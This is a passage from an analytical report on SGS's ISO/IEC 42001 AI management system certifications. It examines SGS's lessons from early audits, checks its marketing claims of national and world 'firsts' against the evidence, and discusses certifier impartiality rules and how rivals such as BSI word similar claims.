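SGS's *Ensuring safe and reliable AI* (2026) names among its other clients JANUS Services, which serves the construction sector, and DYXnet, which offers AI services based on large language models. In June 2026 SGS certified the law firm ECIJA Abogados, as it announced in *ECIJA Abogados Becomes First Law Firm in Spain to Attain ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). The same month, Cedars Digital (2026), which makes carbon accounting software with AI features, announced a certificate from SGS and said Deloitte had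 advised it.

### Lessons from the first audits

Cichocki presented SGS's lessons at a workshop on AI security standards on 8 May 2025, when the company had been certifying AI management systems for about nineteen months. He listed five difficulties:

- understanding and implementing complex requirements
- working with a new standard of which few people had experience
- finding the initial time and money
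- keeping up with audits and continual improvement
- fitting the AI management system into existing ones

Godot ran into the second of these, finding few case studies and little outside expertise. The last probably depends on which management systems a company already has. Span had seven certified ones and could extend their routines for internal audits and reviews to AI, but a startup may have none to build on.

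Cichocki also listed good practices, but did not name the clients that used them or show what effect they had. One was to have a mixed team of professionals assess the risks. In the AI Clearing case study, SGS suggests including legal, privacy, operations, marketing, research, sales, human resources, IT and risk staff, depending on how the organization uses AI. For example, an engineer might notice that training data under-represents some customers, and a lawyer would know whether the resulting decisions could break the law. Cichocki also advised choosing controls to fit the risks, including controls not in Annex A.

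Another practice was to run semi-automated tests of AI models' performance, transparency, fairness and security before deployment. Cichocki added that people have to be involved. Software can compare a model's error rates for different groups, but a person must decide what difference is acceptable, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no figure.

Several of his other recommendations apply to almost any IT company, such as using professional governance software, a highly secure data centre and specialist suppliers to monitor infrastructure security. The oddest is to get employees' consent to be questioned if data leaks. This could speed up an investigation, but employees may not feel free to refuse.

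### Reissued certificates, audit findings and totals

SGS has not announced that it reissued any of the four early certificates with accreditation. It did not mention accreditation when it moved AI Clearing's certificate to the published standard. Its June 2025 announcement about Xayn did not mention it either, although SGS had announced its ANAB accreditation by then and cited it for Brookcourt eleven days later. This suggests that Xayn's certificate was still unaccredited, but the evidence is weak because SGS had also left accreditation out of its first announcement about Godot.

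SGS has published favourable remarks by its auditors, one of whom called AI Clearing's governance and data management "among the best we've seen". But it has not published audit reports for these clients or the number of nonconformities its auditors recorded, so outsiders can't judge how strict the audits were. Certifiers normally keep such details confidential.

SGS has not published a total number of certificates either. In May 2025, Cichocki presented six clients as a selection, and in October SGS (2025) listed only several "firsts". The fifteen organizations named here are therefore a minimum.

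## How SGS presented its milestones, and how the claims hold up

SGS has presented its work on ISO/IEC 42001 as a series of firsts for the company, a country, an industry or the world. Most of these claims hold up when read with their qualifiers, but SGS has sometimes left the qualifiers out of headlines and lists.

| Claim | Kind of first | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| SGS's first certificate (AI Clearing, 2023) | Company | Yes, against the final draft |
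| SGS's first accredited certificate (Changi, 2025) | Company | Yes |
| China's first certificate (OrionStar, 2024) | National | Probably |
| Germany's first certificate (Xayn, 2024) | National | Probably |
| Japan's first certificate (Godot, 2025) | National | Probably |
| First certificate for airport customer services (Changi, 2025) | Sector | Probably, but the category is narrow |
| First to deliver AI management system certification | World | Probably, if the final draft counts |
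| First with two accreditations | World | Probably |

### National and sector firsts

To be sure it had issued a country's first certificate, SGS would have to know about every certificate its rivals had issued there, including unaccredited ones, because a single earlier one would disprove the claim.

In China, the nearest known rival is Alibaba Cloud, which the China Quality Certification Centre certified on 28 August 2024 (CQC, 2024), about seven weeks after OrionStar received its certificate. In Japan, the camera maker i-PRO obtained a certificate from BSI on 10 May 2025, according to Security Informed (2025), about three weeks after SGS announced Godot's. Xayn itself made the German claim in December 2024, and SGS repeated it six months later. No earlier German certificate has been found.

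SGS was more cautious about Godot at first. In April 2025 it called the certificate SGS's first in Japan. By July it was calling the certificate Japan's first, and in September it published the April wording again.

SGS described OrionStar's certificate as China's first and as the first SGS certificate in Asia, but OrionStar went further and announced "Asia's First" certification. OrionStar's claim is wrong, because the home appliance division of LG Electronics had already received a certificate from the Korean Standards Association on 19 January 2024, according to LG Electronics' *‘책임 있는 AI 기술 활용’ 국제표준 인증 획득* (2024).

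In the main sector claim, an SGS manager called Changi's certificate the world's first for "airport customer services". Few organizations could compete for that title, so it reveals little about SGS or Changi.

### Missing qualifiers

In the headline of its Changi announcement, SGS called the certification "First-Ever Accredited", but in the text it wrote "our first-ever accredited" certificate. Only the wording in the text is correct, because Evisort had received an accredited certificate from Schellman more than four months earlier.

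The label "FDIS", for final draft international standard, also disappeared over time. SGS put it in the headline of its 2023 announcement of AI Clearing's certificate, and still used it when mentioning the certificate in February 2025. Cichocki left it out of his list of clients in May 2025, as did a December press release by SGS (2025). Leaving it out is fair when describing AI Clearing's current status, because SGS later certified the company against the published standard. The omission matters more when SGS uses the certificate to show how early it started, because the standard had not yet been published in October 2023.

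The clearest exaggeration is on an October 2025 web page that lists five SGS achievements under the heading "Many world firsts". Two were firsts for SGS and three were national firsts, so none was a world first. A month earlier, SGS had listed the same five, plus Brookcourt's certificate, under the accurate heading "Many firsts across the world". The October page gives an address in Doha, so a local office may have shortened the heading. The page leaves out the two world firsts that SGS had claimed in May.

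### The two world firsts claimed in May 2025

Both claims appear in the slides Cichocki presented on 8 May 2025. The first is that SGS was "first to deliver AI management system certification".

AI Clearing's certificate is good evidence for this. SGS issued it shortly after the final draft came out, so rivals had little time to certify anyone against that draft first. AI Clearing announced that it was the first technology company in the world to hold such a certificate. In its own announcement, SGS had claimed only that the certificate was the first SGS had issued.

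However, France's national testing laboratory, LNE, launched a certification scheme for AI processes in July 2021 and gave its first certificate to Axionable, a consultancy, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. LNE examined how Axionable designed, developed and evaluated its AI, but did not certify the results. *Certification of Processes for AI* (Delaborde, 2023) describes the scheme as covering machine learning from design to maintenance in operation. This resembles part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the international standard also covers matters such as top management's AI policy and effects on society. SGS's claim therefore holds if "AI management system" has its ISO meaning, but if the term means any audited way of managing AI development, LNE was first by about two years.

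It is less certain who issued the first certificate against the published standard. LG's certificate dates from January 2024, and SGS has not dated its follow-up assessment of AI Clearing. The SGS case study that mentions the follow-up has a 2023 copyright notice. If the notice is right, SGS finished the follow-up within weeks of the standard's publication and before LG received its certificate. But companies often forget to update copyright notices, so this is weak evidence.

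Cichocki presented the second claim, that SGS was the first certifier with two accreditations, nine days after the ANAB announcement. The main rivals, Schellman, A-LIGN, BSI and DNV, each appear to have had one at the time. None could have had a second from Britain, because UKAS did not accredit its first certifier, BSI, until November 2025. Earlier that year, UKAS had listed BSI, Schellman and five others as still "nearing completion". TÜV NORD (2026) announced "not one but two accreditations" in January 2026, more than eight months after SGS's slides.

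There is a small doubt about SGS's claim because Intertek's Australian business was the first that JASANZ accredited for AI management systems. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* is undated, and Intertek would also have needed a second accreditation by early May 2025 to contradict the claim. SGS's claim also counts the whole group, since SGS has not said whether the same subsidiary holds both accreditations.

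### Two announcements of one accreditation

SGS announced its American accreditation twice, for different audiences. The April 2025 announcement was mostly about management systems and directed questions to Cichocki, the product manager. In it, SGS claimed to hold more national accreditations than any other company, without giving a number, but did not describe the American accreditation as a first.

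The release of 12 May came from the corporate office and listed investor relations contacts. It quoted SGS's chief executive, Géraldine Picaud, as saying that the accreditation "strengthens our leadership in Digital Trust". SGS also cited its 2027 target for digital trust revenue, which explains why it wants investors to notice the accreditation. It did not say how much of the CHF 200 million increase it expects from AI certification, so the figure does not show how large the certification business is.

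SGS said in both announcements that ANAB's approval "allows" it to offer the standard to clients around the world. But SGS had already been issuing certificates, including accredited ones. The April approval gave it the right to issue certificates under ANAB's accreditation.

In the May release, SGS also described itself as accredited to "certify organizations for their responsible use" of AI. This overstates what an audit shows, because a company can pass and still put a harmful system into service, or use AI carelessly in a division the certificate doesn't cover. Later in the release, SGS described the standard more carefully, as a structured way to demonstrate responsible use through governance, oversight and risk management.

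The April announcement was better but still claimed too much. In it, a manager said that certification ensures a management system is "effective and in line with the requirements", which is close to what auditors examine. But SGS also listed among the benefits that clients can "ensure that all relevant safeguards are in place", and an audit based on samples can't establish that.

According to NABCB, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier's advertising to be "accurate and not misleading" and its contracts to forbid clients from implying that a management system certificate covers a product. SGS's marketing nevertheless quoted the claim by AI Clearing's chief executive that the certificate proves his company's AI models are trustworthy. He was speaking for AI Clearing, but SGS chose to use the quotation.

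### Training, gap assessments and impartiality

SGS can earn money from a client well before the certification audit. Its product sheet lists training and workshops, then a gap assessment to find weaknesses, then the two audit stages and regular surveillance visits. The client pays for all of these. Auditors may be reluctant to fail a system that their colleagues helped the client prepare, and a certifier known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

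The standards for certifiers address the first problem. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, and any company it controls, from providing management system consultancy. If a related company has advised the client, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that client's system. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management.

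Some training and preparatory work is still allowed, as the text reproduced by NABCB shows:

- A certifier may teach public courses if it provides only generic, publicly available information. This exception doesn't cover in-house courses or training tailored to a client.
- It may assess a client before the audit if the sole purpose is to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.
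- It may not give company-specific advice, carry out internal audits under another name, or use preparatory work to justify a shorter certification audit.
- During an audit, it may point out opportunities for improvement, but may not recommend specific solutions.

SGS's public courses fit these rules if the content is generic. It is less clear whether the gap assessment does, because SGS's service page promises to pinpoint "improvement areas" and help clients "prioritize actions", which goes beyond determining scope and readiness. The assessors are probably within the rules if they only tell a client that it has no process for impact assessments, but designing that process for the client would be consultancy.

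Some of SGS's other marketing is even less precise. In September 2025 SGS promised to guide clients "every step of the way", including through implementation, and a German SGS brochure offers "Unterstützung" (support) for improving the management system. Taken literally, either could mean consultancy, but they may equally be sales language for courses and audits.

The available accounts don't establish whether SGS advised the clients it audited. AI Clearing's chief executive described a later SGS audit of the company's data quality management as "a collaborative process that helped us strengthen our systems". SGS wrote that Godot had prepared with minimal guidance "until our expert auditors became involved". Auditors are allowed to explain requirements and findings, so neither remark proves a breach. At least two clients got their advice elsewhere, Cedars Digital from Deloitte and Brookcourt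 from a sister company.

The second problem is that clients choose and pay their auditor, and no rule prevents this. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does require certifiers to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality, and to consult a balanced group of interested parties about the risks. Accreditation bodies check these arrangements. A certifier that ignored them would risk its accreditation, so it also has a commercial reason to be strict.

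SGS must publish its impartiality policy and explain how it conducts audits and handles complaints. Anyone can look up a certificate in its client directory. But what a client paid and whether it bought a gap assessment are normally confidential. A buyer who cares about independence can ask the certified company about both.

### How rivals announce their firsts

SGS's competitors use much the same language. On 16 October 2024 BSI (2024) announced KPMG Australia as the first organization in the world to achieve certification "by BSI". (In its accreditation announcement that December, BSI dated the certification a month later.) SGS had certified AI Clearing a year earlier, but some trade press headlines left out "by BSI", including Accountancy Age's *KPMG Australia becomes the first organisation to achieve AI management system certification* (2024) and techpartner.news' *KPMG Australia becomes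 world's first to achieve ISO AI certification* (2024).

BSI has blurred the distinction itself. In April 2026, BSI (2026) announced in a headline that Sekuro "is first to achieve BSI AI certification", although KPMG Australia had done so eighteen months earlier. The text limits the claim to cybersecurity businesses in Australia. On the same day, BSI (2026) called WPH Digital the first digital business in Asia to achieve certification, which can't be true across all certifiers because Alibaba Cloud had been certified in 2024. DNV announced "the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the Netherlands" in a headline, but the text described the customer as DNV's own first there.

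BSI's claims about accreditation are more precise, but they depend on which accreditation bodies it counts. In November 2025 BSI was the first certifier with both British and Dutch accreditation, although SGS already had two accreditations from other countries. In March 2026 BSI claimed the first "triple accreditation", naming ANAB, UKAS and RvA.

In its November release, BSI also warned of a "'wild west' of unchecked or unaccredited providers". The concern is reasonable, but BSI named no such providers and was advertising its own accreditation. It had announced KPMG Australia's certificate almost eight weeks before it announced any accreditation for the standard. SGS had done the same with its first four clients.
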